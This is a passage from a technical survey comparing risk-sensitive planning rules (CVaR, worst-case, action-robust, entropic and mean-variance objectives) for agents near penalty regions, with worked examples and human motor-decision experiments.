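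| Detour | Detour | 8.0 |
| Shortcut | Detour | 7.5 |
| Detour | Shortcut | 19.65 |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | 20.5 |

The best policy takes the shortcut only after a delay. Delayed runs are all among the worst 10% whatever the agent does next, so only their average loss matters, and the shortcut adds an average of 2 to it while the detour adds 3. Without a delay, runs that entered the penalty region would make up much of the worst 10%, so avoiding entry is worth far more than the 3 added by the detour. Although the agent faces the same options in the same place with or without a delay, no policy that ignores the delay does as well.

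Chow and colleagues handle this by adding the current level of α to the state. In the example, α starts at 10%. It rises to 100%, where CVaR is the plain average, if there is a delay, and falls to 5.3% if there isn't. Their algorithm uses a form of the Bellman equation to work backwards through these combined states, although later researchers found that this recursion can miss the best policy. Another method, which they credit to Bäuerle and Ott, records the cost so far and relies on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For a fixed z, the agent minimises its average cost in excess of z, and the cost so far determines how much of z is left.

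Designers may not want this behaviour. If the penalty represents hitting a pedestrian, a robot's earlier delay is no reason to give the pedestrian less protection. The behaviour arises because CVaR combines the delay and the collision in one total. A separate limit on the risk of collision would avoid it.

### Applying CVaR to the whole run or to every step

Static CVaR applies once, to the total cost of a run. Nested CVaR, which Rigter calls dynamic, applies at every step to the cost still to come. In his example, a run has two random transitions, each with two equally likely outcomes. This gives four equally likely total costs, of which the two highest are 4 and 2. Static CVaR at 50% averages those two and gives 3. Nested CVaR at 50% counts only the worse outcome of each transition and gives 4.

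Nested CVaR needs no memory of past costs. In the delay example, an agent using it evaluates the shortcut afresh, at 20 against 3 for the detour, so it takes the detour in both cases. Its plan at the start matches the plan it would make later, a property Rigter calls time consistency. Static CVaR lacks this property, so an agent that planned with it and then replanned after the delay, again at 10%, would abandon the shortcut it had planned to take.

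The drawback of nested CVaR is that its caution can compound, because it gives the adversary a new budget at every step. The agent two cells from the cliff has a 10% chance of slipping on each move, which is more than an α of 5%. Nested CVaR therefore treats each slip, and so the fall, as certain, while static CVaR counts the fall as 20% likely. Chow and colleagues call nested CVaR very conservative.

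That description doesn't fit every penalty region. Suppose an agent takes ten steps beside an edge, with a 0.1% chance of entry at each, and the first entry ends the run. At α = 5%, the effective probability of entry is 19.9% under static CVaR and 18.3% under nested CVaR, so the nested rule is slightly more lenient. The nested rule is more cautious mainly where the agent enters only after several slips in a row.

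### Choosing among policies with the same CVaR

CVaR depends only on an agent's worst runs. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2022) showed that many policies can therefore share the best CVaR but have very different average costs.

In their example, α is 10%. The first move leads to a bad state with probability 10% and to a good state otherwise. Runs through the bad state have an average cost of 10, which is the best achievable CVaR, and VaR is also 10. In the good state, the agent has three actions. One can lead to a total cost of 20, which would raise CVaR. The other two never lead to a total cost above 10, so CVaR is 10 with either. The method of Chow and colleagues picks the one with the smaller worst-case cost, although the other has a lower average cost.

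Rigter and colleagues add a second stage. The agent follows the CVaR policy until it reaches a point from which its total cost can no longer exceed VaR. From then on it minimises average cost, using only actions that meet the condition

cost so far + worst possible remaining cost ≤ VaR.

This again requires a record of the cost so far. They tested the method on four tasks, with 20,000 runs each. These are the results at α = 2%, where lower costs are better:

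| Task | CVaR at 2%: one stage / two stages | Average cost, one stage | Average cost, two stages | Lowest average cost, ignoring CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock control | 386 / 387 | 286 | 250 | 236 |
| Betting game | 95 / 95 | 95 | 95 | 58 |
| Submarine treasure hunt | 502 / 503 | 403 | 352 | 315 |
| Driving across Los Angeles | 210 / 211 | 167 | 164 | 120 |

The second stage recovered 71% of the average performance lost by using the CVaR objective in stock control, 58% in the treasure hunt, and only 7% in the driving task, which used real traffic data. It recovered nothing in the betting game at α = 2%, where the best policy is never to bet. At α = 20%, the agent does bet, and after a jackpot it can keep betting with no chance of a bad total. In that case, the second stage lowered the average cost from 83 to 76. Computation took 5% to 30% longer in three of the tasks and 150% longer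 in stock control.

Near a penalty region, the second stage may do little to reduce average cost. If entries are rarer than α and the penalty is large, any entry takes the total cost above VaR. As long as every action carries some chance of entry, the agent can't meet the condition and has to keep following the original CVaR policy. It can minimise average cost only after it has moved out of reach of the region.

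## When does planning for the worst case make sense under noise?

A worst-case rule works near a penalty region when the noise has a known limit and the agent can accept staying far enough away that the noise cannot carry it into the region. When the noise has no limit, it can carry the agent into the region from any aim point. The worst outcomes then differ only in the amount of travel, so the agent minimizes travel and goes to the edge of the region.

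### The minimax recursion

Worst-case planning needs only one change to the Bellman equation. A maximum over the next states replaces the average:

V(s) = min over u of max over s′ of [ c(s, u) + γ V(s′) ],

where s′ runs over every next state with P(s′ | s, u) above zero. The recursion uses which outcomes are possible and ignores how likely they are.

*SQT* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, restates a learning version that Heger published in 1994. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, u) of the worst cost of taking action u in state s. After each step, with cost c, it updates the estimate:

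Q(s, u) ← max[ Q(s, u), c + γ min over u′ of Q(s′, u′) ].

The estimate can only rise, so one slip off a cliff raises it permanently, however many safe passages follow. But if the estimate starts low, the agent ignores the danger until it first slips.

*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same rule for rewards and calls it "Worst Path". Nested CVaR approaches this rule as α falls to zero, but the paper's results for nested CVaR depend on 1/α, which then grows without limit. Worst Path therefore needs its own algorithm and analysis.

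Under replacement noise, the worst-case recursion can give every action the same value. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid, any move can send the agent in any of the four directions, so the worst possible next cell is the same whichever move it chooses. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer a step away from an error state to a step towards it.

### Bounded and unbounded noise near an edge

In the aim-point task with normal noise, the worst-case cost of a margin a is a + K, because a large enough error can carry the agent into the region from any distance. The minimum is at a = 0, where the agent enters in half of all runs. Raising K doesn't move the minimum, because it adds the same amount to the worst-case cost of every aim point. No margin satisfies a worst-case constraint, which requires the agent to stay out whatever the noise does.

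Suppose instead that the designer assumes errors of at most 3σ. A margin of 3σ then rules out entry and has a worst-case loss of 3σ, while any smaller margin still risks the penalty K. The agent therefore keeps the full 3σ margin if K is above 3σ and goes to the edge if K is below it. With K = 10, the margin is 3 at σ = 1. At σ = 4, ruling out entry would require a margin of 12, which is more than K, so the agent keeps no margin. A worst-case constraint would require the margin of 12 regardless of K.

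If the noise is really normal, the choice of where to cut it off has the same role as the choice of δ in a chance constraint. These are the results for K = 10 and σ = 1:

| Assumed largest error | Margin | True violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 2 | 2.3% |
| 3σ | 3 | 0.13% |
| 4σ | 4 | 0.003% |
| More than 10σ | 0 | 50% |

A designer who picks 3σ implicitly accepts a 0.13% risk. The last row shows the more dangerous mistake. Assuming larger errors to be cautious widens the margin up to 10σ, but beyond that the agent keeps no margin at all, because it won't travel more than 10 to avoid a penalty of 10.

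Even with bounded noise, a worst-case margin can become wide over a long run. Suppose each step shifts the agent sideways by a uniform error of at most 0.1, and the agent can't correct its position for 50 steps. In the worst case, all the errors point the same way and add up to 5. Independent errors mostly cancel, so a margin of about 1.3 is enough to keep the final position out of the region with 99.9% probability. If the agent can measure its position and correct it fully after every step, the worst case shrinks to a single error of 0.1. Worst-case planning therefore needs a much smaller margin when the agent has good feedback.

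### Adversaries with limited control

A robust MDP replaces the single transition law with a set of possible laws, and the agent minimises its average cost under the worst law in the set. Rigter points out that this approach guards against not knowing the law but is neutral towards the randomness within each law. If the designer knows the noise distribution exactly, the set contains one law and the agent minimises average cost.

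*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains how to find the worst transition law for a fixed policy. If the adversary can choose the law in each state independently of the other states, its problem is an MDP whose actions are transition laws. The adversary then has an optimal strategy that makes the same choice every time the process returns to a state, without randomising.

Action-robust models limit the adversary to interfering with the agent's actions. The replacement, or takeover, model of Tessler and colleagues defines a robust MDP from a single number, the takeover probability q, so the designer doesn't have to specify a set of laws. The value of a state becomes

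V(s) = (1 − q) min over u of Q(s, u) + q max over b of Q(s, b),

where Q(s, u) is the cost of action u plus the average value of the next state. At q = 0 this is the ordinary Bellman equation, and at q = 1 the adversary makes every choice.

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, proposed the same rule for systems such as power grids, where attacks and failures are rare but serious. Their agent uses its own value estimates to calculate the adversary's best action, so it can prepare for a takeover without experiencing one. They proved that the result approaches the ordinary optimum as q falls to zero. Their general version also allows a random or faulty controller in the adversary's place.

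A possible takeover doesn't change the agent's choice in the aim-point task, because the adversary's term is the same whatever the agent does. The best margin stays at 1.66. The takeover model matters in tasks with several steps, where it makes the agent avoid positions from which a few bad actions would be disastrous, such as a path beside a cliff when q is 20%.

| Distance from the cliff | Bad moves in a row needed to fall | Probability, adversary | Probability, random replacement |
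|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 cells | 2 | 4% | 0.25% |
| 3 cells | 3 | 0.8% | 0.0125% |

The last column assumes that chance picks evenly among four moves. The second cell from the edge is fairly safe when the replacement move is random but still dangerous when an adversary chooses it, so an agent that plans for the adversary may stay farther from the edge.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, tested such an agent on a 4-by-12 grid with a cliff along one side. Each move gave a reward of −1, and a fall gave −100 and sent the agent back to the start. They trained with q = 20%, then replaced some actions with either random actions or steps towards the cliff. Across this task and a pole-balancing task, the robust agent earned much more reward overall than one trained without an adversary.

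In Tessler and colleagues' displacement model, the system carries out (1 − q)u + qb, where b is the adversary's action. The best policy may have to randomise in this model, but never has to in the takeover model. Suppose a robot heading for a narrow post can steer anywhere from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right), and hits the post if the executed steering is 0. With q = 50%, an adversary that knows the robot always steers left can steer right and cause a collision every time. If the robot picks a side at random, the adversary knows the probabilities but not which side was picked, so it can cancel the steering only half the time.

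An adversary might be able to shift the aim point by up to ε, in addition to the normal noise. Near an edge, it always pushes towards the penalty region, so the agent adds ε to its margin. With K = 10, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the margin grows from 1.66 to 2.16, and the violation probability is 1.5% if there is no adversary. But once ε exceeds about 7.9, the agent drops its margin and goes to the edge, as it does when the assumed noise bound is too wide.

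### Random and worst-case disturbances in an experiment

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much worse deliberate disturbances are than random ones. An adversary can shift each component of an action by at most ε. The method estimates one value function without disturbances and another that assumes the worst shift at every future step. It trains the policy on a mixture of the two, with a weight of 40% to 60% on each, so it is a compromise between ordinary and worst-case planning.

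They combined the method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and tested it on simulated robots. These are the average scores for a two-legged walker:

| Training | No disturbance | Random shifts | Worst-case shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 4,324 | 4,283 | 1,319 |
| PPO with random noise | 4,366 | 4,393 | 899 |
| PPO with the worst-case method | 4,705 | 4,650 | 1,936 |

Random shifts lowered the ordinary policy's score by 1%, while deliberately chosen shifts lowered it by 69%. Training with random noise gave no protection against deliberate shifts. A robot that faces only random errors of this size therefore has little need for worst-case training, although that training gave the highest score in every column.

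The best competing method, a simplified version of Nie and colleagues' own, scored 1,415 under worst-case shifts. They emphasise their 37% improvement over it, but the gap is only about one standard error. Their evidence is stronger for a one-legged hopper, where the scores were 2,575 and 1,852, a gap of more than three standard errors. The "worst-case" shifts come from an approximate search, so the true worst-case scores could be even lower.

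An adversary that is too strong can spoil training. Tessler and colleagues found that their takeover method did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole and suggested that the adversary might have made the task impossible. On most of their other tasks, robust training improved performance even without disturbances. Nie and colleagues got much worse results when they ran the two older methods. On a four-legged robot without disturbances, the better of the two scored 705, compared with 5,548 for ordinary training. The two studies used different baseline algorithms, which may explain part of their disagreement.

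*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes adjusting the adversary's strength to the state, because a disturbance of fixed size may be harmless in open space but make failure unavoidable beside an edge. The method weakens the adversary in critical states so that the agent can still do its task. With intermediate settings, policies trained this way withstood a wider range of disturbances than policies trained at a fixed or randomly chosen strength, and they kept their performance without disturbances.

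### Entropic risk, from the average towards the worst case

Entropic risk keeps the noise distribution but gives bad outcomes exponentially more weight. For a total cost Z and a parameter θ > 0, it is

(1/θ) ln E[exp(θZ)].

Because the logarithm reverses the exponential, the entropic risk of a cost known with certainty is the cost itself. If costs of 1, 2, 4 and 5 are equally likely, the average is 3, and the entropic risk is 3.12 at θ = 0.1, 3.98 at θ = 1 and 4.86 at θ = 10. It approaches the worst case of 5 as θ grows. These four cost values come from an example in *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023). Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that for small θ, entropic risk is close to the average plus θ/2 times the variance. They credit Howard and Matheson with introducing entropic risk to MDPs in 1972.

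θ has units of one over cost. A designer who switches from hours to minutes has to divide θ by 60 to keep the same behaviour.

In the aim-point task, the agent minimises

a + (1/θ) ln(1 + p(exp(θK) − 1)),

where p is the violation probability Φ(−a/σ). With K = 10 and σ = 1, the best margin changes with θ as follows:

| θ | Best margin | Violation probability | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
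| Near 0 (plain average) | 1.66 | 4.8% | 2.14 |
| 0.1 | 1.94 | 2.6% | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 3.03 | 0.12% | 3.05 |
| 1 | 4.20 | 0.0013% | 4.20 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 1 in a billion | 6.00 |
| 5 | 9.67 | 2 in 10²² | 9.67 |
| 5.1 | 0 | 50% | 5.00 |

The agent becomes steadily more cautious until θ reaches about 5.05, when its margin drops from 9.72 to zero. At large θ, the agent treats even a tiny chance of entry almost like certain entry. Halving the probability of entry, p, lowers the objective by at most 0.69/θ, or 0.14 at θ = 5. The penalty term becomes small only when p is below roughly exp(−θK), which requires a margin of about σ√(2θK). That margin reaches K when θ is near K/(2σ²), which is 5 in this case. Beyond that point, the travel needed to avoid the penalty outweighs the penalty. With more noise, the margin drops to zero at a lower θ, about 1.2 when σ is 2.

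Among the four routes, entropic risk selects A for θ up to about 1.5 and D above that. It never selects C, the CVaR choice at 5%. Once θ is large enough to make A unattractive, the exponential weight on a penalty of 1000 already makes C's tiny risk count far more heavily.

Entropic risk also has an adversarial interpretation. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a family of risk measures in which an adversary may change the noise distribution but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the change. For entropic risk, this penalty is 1/θ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. At θ = 0.5 and a margin of 3.03, the adversary raises the chance of entry from 0.12% to 15%. A larger θ reduces the penalty for a given change, and in the limit the adversary can make any possible outcome certain without penalty. CVaR instead sets a fixed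 limit on how much the adversary can change the distribution.

Unlike static CVaR, entropic risk does not make an agent bolder after a bad start. A delay that has already added 10 to the cost multiplies exp(θZ) by the same factor for every action, so it can't change which action is best. In the earlier example of a delayed robot, the agent takes the detour if θ is above about 0.044 and the shortcut if θ is below that, whether or not it was delayed. Baier and colleagues prove that when costs are undiscounted, the best policy needs neither memory nor randomisation, even against an opponent. This makes the policy easier to compute than one for static CVaR.

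### Where a worst-case rule is the right one

Worst-case planning suits disturbances that have a physical limit, especially when nobody knows their probabilities. A valve can't open past its stop, and a motor can't deliver more than its maximum force. As Rigter explains, robust methods need a set of plausible scenarios but no estimate of how likely each one is. If the bound is correct and the task leaves room for the margin, the agent never enters the region, however the errors are distributed within the bound.

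Planning for the worst case also makes sense against an intelligent opponent. Past frequencies are a poor guide to what an attacker will do, because an attacker can look for the rare combination of errors that does the most damage. The walker experiment shows how large the difference can be. But if the opponent is only occasionally in control, the takeover model is more appropriate, since full worst-case planning assumes interference at every step.

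A worst-case model probably overstates the damage when people depart from a plan for their own reasons and don't coordinate to do the most harm. *Neetyabhas* (2026) applies the displacement model to one such case, public health policy, where some people break lockdown rules or refuse vaccines.

The hardest case is a harm that is unacceptable at any probability. Majumdar and Pavone objected that a car that must never crash can't leave the garage. Rigter puts more weight on caution, citing an argument that passengers and regulators would not be very reassured to know that a car typically avoids crashes, and would rather know that it was designed to act conservatively in unlikely situations too, even if that made it slower. He also accepts that worst-case planning can worsen performance in nearly every run to improve it in a very unlikely one.

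A worst-case rule can be enough only if some policy, such as route D, has no chance of causing the harm. The designer should then impose the rule as a constraint rather than an objective. If no policy qualifies, a constraint makes that clear, whereas a worst-case objective can send the agent to the edge. If every policy carries some risk, the designer has to choose between not running the agent and accepting some probability of harm. A designer who runs it can still require the lowest achievable probability or set a chance constraint.

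## Do people with noisy movements follow the expected-penalty rule?

In quick pointing tasks, adults on average aim close to the point that maximises their expected score, much as the expected-penalty rule predicts. In other tasks they depart from the rule. Many aim too close to an edge when the score keeps rising up to it, and many prefer an uncertain amount of effort to a certain amount with the same average.

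### A reward circle and a penalty circle

Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy introduced the pointing experiment in 2003. As *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* describes it, subjects make fast reaching movements to a screen that shows two partly overlapping circles. Touching the green circle earns a reward, touching the red one incurs a penalty, and touching outside both does neither. Because the movement has to be fast, the finger lands some distance from the aim point, and this scatter is the execution noise. Aiming farther from the red circle lowers the risk of a penalty but raises the chance of missing the green circle. This higher chance of a miss has the same role as the travel cost in the aim-point task.

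To find the best aim point, experimenters measure each subject's scatter over many touches and fit a normal distribution to it. They then calculate the expected score for every possible aim point:

G(aim) = Σ (points for a region) × P(landing in that region | aim),

where the sum runs over the green part, the red part and the overlap. The best aim point is the one with the highest G. The calculation uses only the subject's scatter and the points on offer, so experimenters can predict where a subject should aim without fitting anything to where the subject did aim.

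### Adults and children

Dekker and Nardini (2015), in *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, gave a version of this task to 15 adults and 48 children aged 6 to 11. A touch in the target circle earned 1 point and a touch in the penalty circle lost 1 or 5, depending on the condition. Both circles had a radius of 0.9 cm. The adults aimed farther from the penalty circle when the penalty was larger or the circles were closer together, and they shifted by about the optimal distance. A regression of actual on optimal aim points had a slope of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. But the optimal points explained only about half of the variation in the actual ones, so the rule describes the group better than it describes individual adults.

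The children also aimed farther from larger and closer penalties, but not far enough. In the hardest condition, with a penalty of 5 points and the circles at their closest, 6- and 7-year-olds earned only about 40% of the score they could have expected given their own scatter, while adults earned more than 90%. Two further tests ruled out misjudging the penalties or their own accuracy as explanations. Children of all ages judged correctly that losing 5 points once was as bad as losing 1 point five times, and they estimated their chances of hitting circles of various sizes about as well as adults did.

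### When the scatter changes

If people use a model of their own noise, their aim points should change when the noise does. *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty* (Hudson, Tassinari and Landy, 2010) tested this on nine subjects, including one of the researchers. Halfway through each reach, stripes on the screen moved left, moved right or stayed still, in random order. The hand reflexively follows moving stripes, and the reach was too fast for subjects to correct this drift. In eight of the nine, the variance of the horizontal error rose to between 2.5 and 3.8 times its previous value, while the vertical variance did not change. Subjects first practised on small crosshairs without penalties, then aimed at target circles beside a penalty circle that deducted 0 or 5 points.

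The eight affected subjects kept more distance from the penalty circle, but they added the same distance wherever the circle was. They should have added more when it was to the left or right of the target than when it was above or below. Their aim points closely matched those that maximise expected score when noise is equal in all directions, with a regression slope of 0.94. The slope was 0.34 for aim points calculated from the true shape of the noise. The stripes did not affect the ninth subject's reaches, and this subject aimed at the same points in both sessions.

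Without the moving stripes, the subjects' aim points gave 97% of the best achievable expected score. With the stripes, the affected subjects' mistake reduced this to 72%, and the mistake did not shrink over 720 test reaches. Subjects also changed their aim points as soon as the penalties appeared, which suggests that they had learned about their noise during practice rather than finding better aim points by trial and error.

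### Sensitivity to the variability of cost

A person can also care about how much the cost varies from one attempt to the next. The mean–variance rule, which is common in finance, adds this to the average:

minimise E[Z] + β Var(Z).

When β is zero, this is the expected-penalty objective. A positive β makes variability undesirable, and a negative one makes it attractive. In the aim-point task, the variance is K²p(1 − p), where p is the violation probability. With K = 10 and σ = 1, a β of 0.1 widens the best margin from 1.66 to 2.03 and lowers p from 4.8% to 2.1%. A β of −0.1 shrinks the margin to 0.89 and raises p to 19%.

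Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, found aversion to variability in a steering task. Six subjects guided a ball towards the centre of a target line for one second while random forces pushed it sideways. The penalty in points was the square of the final miss plus a term for the square of the steering force, and subjects had to keep their average total low. With squared penalties, an agent that minimises the average steers equally hard from a given position whatever the noise level. Five of the six subjects steered harder under stronger noise when the steering penalty was low, and four did so when it was high. They accepted a certain penalty for steering to reduce an uncertain penalty for missing. The paper models this with entropic risk, which is close to the mean–variance rule when θ is small.

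The same researchers found mostly the opposite attitude when the penalty was physical effort. In Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2011), *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off*, subjects chose between holding a handle against a spring 10 cm from its starting point and a gamble. In the gamble, they first tried to hit a small target, then had to hold the handle at a closer, easier position if they hit it or a farther, harder one if they missed. The researchers changed the target size and the two distances to vary the gamble's average effort while keeping its variance fixed. They could then find the average at which each subject was indifferent between the gamble and the certain effort.

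Of the 14 subjects analysed, nine were risk-seeking, two were risk-averse, and three were indistinguishable from risk-neutral. Their β values ranged from −0.46 to 0.2 per centimetre. A subject with a β of −0.12 would be indifferent between a guaranteed 10 cm and a gamble that averaged 12.4 cm with a variance of 20 cm². The mean–variance rule fitted the choices better than prospect theory, a model from economics in which people distort both probabilities and values.

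### A score that rises up to the edge

Ota, Shinya and colleagues (2019), in *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, used a task similar to the aim-point task. Subjects moved a pen quickly towards a line 30 cm away and back. Longer reaches scored more, up to 100 points at the line, but a reach that crossed the line scored nothing.

If the score falls linearly to zero 23 cm short of the line, crossing the line is about as bad as stopping 23 cm too early, so K is equivalent to about 23 cm of travel. For a scatter of σ = 2 cm, the best margin is then about 3.5 cm, and 3.9% of reaches cross the line, the same percentage Ota and colleagues give.

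Most of the 21 subjects aimed closer to the line than this calculation recommends for their own scatter, while others stayed too far back. On the second day, 11 of them saw a plot of their last 50 endpoints after every block of trials, but this made little difference. Seven of the 11 kept their original bias, and the group's average distance from the best aim point was 0.39 cm, against 0.30 cm for the ten subjects who saw no plot. The data were about three times as likely if the plots had no effect as if they helped, fairly modest evidence from two small groups.

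Subjects also made mistakes in a final task that didn't require accurate movement. They saw a picture of a noise distribution and placed it where they thought it would earn the highest average score. They did better with uniform noise, where the best choice is to put the edge of the distribution on the line, than with normal noise. Not knowing their own scatter therefore can't fully explain their errors.

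These errors may persist partly because they lower the average score only slightly, even when they make crossing the line much more likely. At σ = 2 cm, aiming 0.39 cm too close to the line raises the share of reaches that cross it from 3.9% to 5.8%, but lowers the average score by only about 0.3 points out of 81. Aiming 1.15 cm too close roughly triples the share of crossings, to 11.6%, but lowers the average score by only about 4%.

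### Competition changes the aim point

In *Optimizing motor decision-making through competition with opponents*, Ota, Tanae and colleagues (2020) had people do the same task against an opponent. On their own, subjects in the two main competition groups aimed 0.68 cm and 1.15 cm too close to the line on average. In the first five trials against a computer opponent, they moved their aim back by 0.79 cm and 1.06 cm. Subjects who played against another person also became more cautious at the start.

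The later effect depended on the opponent. Nine subjects faced an opponent that aimed at the optimal point, and in the last 50 trials they still aimed 0.56 cm too close to the line. Eight faced an opponent that became increasingly cautious, and their average aim point ended up almost exactly at the optimum. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.59 cm too far back to 0.57 cm too close, so the result doesn't show that each subject aimed well. Ten subjects who kept practising alone aimed 0.88 cm too close.

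This isn't clear evidence that competition helps people calculate better. The instruction had changed from maximising the total score to beating the opponent over ten trials, and the aim point with the highest expected score is not always the one most likely to win. A player who is far behind before the last trial may need a long reach to win, even if its expected score is lower.

*Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning* (Tanae, Ota and Takiyama, 2021) compared competing with an opponent, cooperating with a partner and watching a partner, using seven groups of six people. Only competition with a cautious opponent changed the aim points significantly. The data for that group came from the 2020 experiment, so this was not an independent replication. With six people in each group, the study could also have missed moderate effects of cooperating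 or watching.

### Why the experiments disagree

The tasks differ in how the payoff changes near the edge, where the noise comes from, and whether the penalty is in points or effort.

| Task | Subjects | Payoff or cost | Behaviour compared with the expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing (Dekker and Nardini) | 15 adults | Constant reward inside the target | Close on average |
| Pointing with added noise (Hudson and colleagues) | 9 | Constant reward inside the target | Close, if noise is assumed equal in all directions |
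| Reaching towards a line (Ota and colleagues) | 21 | Reward rises to the edge, then drops to zero | Mostly too close to the edge |
| Choosing an effort (Nagengast and colleagues) | 14 | Physical effort | Mostly risk-seeking |
| Steering a ball (Nagengast and colleagues) | 6 | Squared costs in points, external noise | Mostly risk-averse |

The best evidence on how the shape of the payoff affects performance comes from Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2015), *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal*, because they varied the shape within a single task. Their 37 subjects tried to press a button 2.3 seconds after a signal. When the score fell equally for early and late presses, the subjects' timing was close to optimal. When the score rose up to the target time and then dropped to zero, they pressed too late, and with the pattern reversed, they pressed too early. In both cases they pressed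 too close to the drop. A button press takes the same effort whenever it happens, so a wish to save effort can't explain the bias.

The success with symmetric payoffs is weak evidence that people take account of their noise, because the middle is the best place to aim however large the scatter is. The pointing task is a better test, because its best aim point does depend on scatter. Its penalty circle is also on one side of the target, so a one-sided penalty alone doesn't cause the bias. The rising reward is a more likely cause. In the reaching and one-sided timing tasks, the highest scores are right beside the drop, while in the pointing task a touch near the penalty circle earns no more than any other touch in the target.

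Nagengast and colleagues suggest other reasons why earlier experiments found people to be neutral towards risk. Those experiments included *Optimal Compensation for Temporal Uncertainty in Movement Planning*, which applied the expected-score calculation to the timing of reaches by five subjects. The experiments did not vary the mean and variance of the payoff separately, so they could not isolate a response to variance. The stakes in the pointing studies were also tiny, at most 2.5 cents gained or 12.5 cents lost per reach. People may value such small amounts in proportion to their size, even if they don't value larger sums that way.

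They suggest that their own two experiments gave opposite results because people are overconfident about noise in their own movements but wary of noise from outside. They did not test this idea, and it fits poorly with the results from children in the pointing task, who took too much risk even though they judged their own accuracy about as well as adults did.

### What near-optimal aiming can establish

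Aiming close to the best point doesn't show that people calculate expected scores. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* warns that experiments of this kind are not very sensitive tests of what subjects know about their own noise. Ota and Maloney (2024), in *Dissecting Bayes*, point out that simpler rules can produce almost the same scores. They tested this with a visual task in which subjects saw 5 or 30 dots and made decisions about the distribution the dots came from. A model that relied on a single extreme dot explained those decisions better than the full calculation did. In a pointing task, someone who just kept their worst recent miss clear of the penalty circle might also score well.

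A close match between people's aim points and the expected-penalty rule doesn't show that maximising expected score is the right objective. In the pointing studies, participants were told to earn as many points as possible, and the experimenters set the value of each penalty in advance. Gains and losses largely average out over hundreds of reaches, so the aim point with the highest expected score is also a good way to earn a high total. A surgeon working close to an artery doesn't have hundreds of low-stakes attempts, and so has good reason to keep a wider margin than one chosen to maximise expected points.

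## How much performance does each formulation give up?

In the aim-point task, every rule gives up the same amount of performance for the same level of risk. In more complicated tasks the amounts can differ, and simulations often show large differences in return between the rules. But much of the difference comes from the learning algorithms, which often violate the limits or produce policies that perform worse than necessary.

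### One curve in the aim-point task

The agent's only loss of performance in this task is the distance it travels, which equals its margin. These are the margins under five rules when σ is 1:

| Rule | Margin (travel cost) | Violation probability | Penalty K that gives the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty, K = 10 | 1.66 | 4.8% | 10 |
| Chance constraint, 1% | 2.33 | 1% | 37.5 |
| Limit on CVaR of depth, 1% | 2.67 | 0.38% | 87 |
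| Expected penalty, K = 100 | 2.72 | 0.33% | 100 |
| Worst case, errors of at most 3σ | 3.00 | 0.13% if the noise is really normal | 226 |

Every rule has a matching penalty, so they all correspond to points on the same trade-off curve. The 1% limit, for example, matches a penalty of exactly 37.5. Moving from 1.66 to 2.33 adds 0.67 in travel and prevents 38 entries per 1,000 landings. Moving another 0.67, to 3.00, prevents only about 9 more.

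Comparing a penalty of 10 with the CVaR limit would suggest that CVaR is safer but adds travel. Comparing a penalty of 100 with the same limit would suggest the opposite. These differences depend only on the settings. A fair test fixes the violation probability and compares travel, or fixes travel and compares the violation probability. In this task, every such test gives equal results.

The rules can differ when there are several regions. In the four-route task, multiplying both penalties by the same factor makes the expected-penalty agent switch from route A to route C at a factor of about 12, and from C to D at 200. No factor makes it choose B, the route chosen under a 1% chance constraint. The rules can also differ when harm grows with depth or when a task has several steps.

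When the rules choose different policies, the loss depends on how the designer measures performance. By average total cost, B is 0.5 worse than A, C is 5.51 worse and D is 7.5 worse. By CVaR at 5%, A is 3.8 worse than C. Most experimenters report average return, which favours rules that maximise it.

### Three reasons for a lower return

A policy trained under a limit can earn less reward than an unconstrained one for three reasons. First, the designer asked for caution, and even the best policy within the limit gives up some reward. Second, the algorithm may replace the limit with a stricter condition that is easier to work with, which rules out some policies the limit permits. Third, training may fail to find the best policy that remains.

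Suppose the aim-point agent would keep a margin of 1.66 without a limit, and its designer limits the probability of entering the region to 1%. The limit adds 0.67 in travel, and replacing it with a CVaR limit adds another 0.34. If training then stops at a margin of 3.2, failed optimisation adds the last 0.53. Failed optimisation can also make an algorithm appear to give up less performance. If training stops at a margin of 2.0, the agent travels less than the 1% limit requires, but it enters the region in 2.3% of landings.

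Separating the three losses requires knowing the best policy at each stage, which exact methods can find in small tasks. Meggendorfer gives two algorithms, one based on linear programming and one that repeatedly updates the value of each state, and proves that both find the lowest CVaR. If their policies have a higher average cost, failed optimisation therefore can't be the reason. Some of the increase may still be avoidable, because policies with the same CVaR can have different average costs.

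Researchers usually don't know the best return that a neural-network policy could achieve, but they can compare the policies they have. If another policy meets the same limit and has a higher return, the difference can't be due to the limit.

### A looser limit with a higher cost

That comparison shows an optimisation failure in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018). In one of the paper's tasks, a buyer decides when to buy something. The price starts at 1 and at each step either doubles, with a probability of 65%, or halves. Each step of waiting adds 0.1 to the cost, later costs count for less, and the buyer has at most 20 steps.

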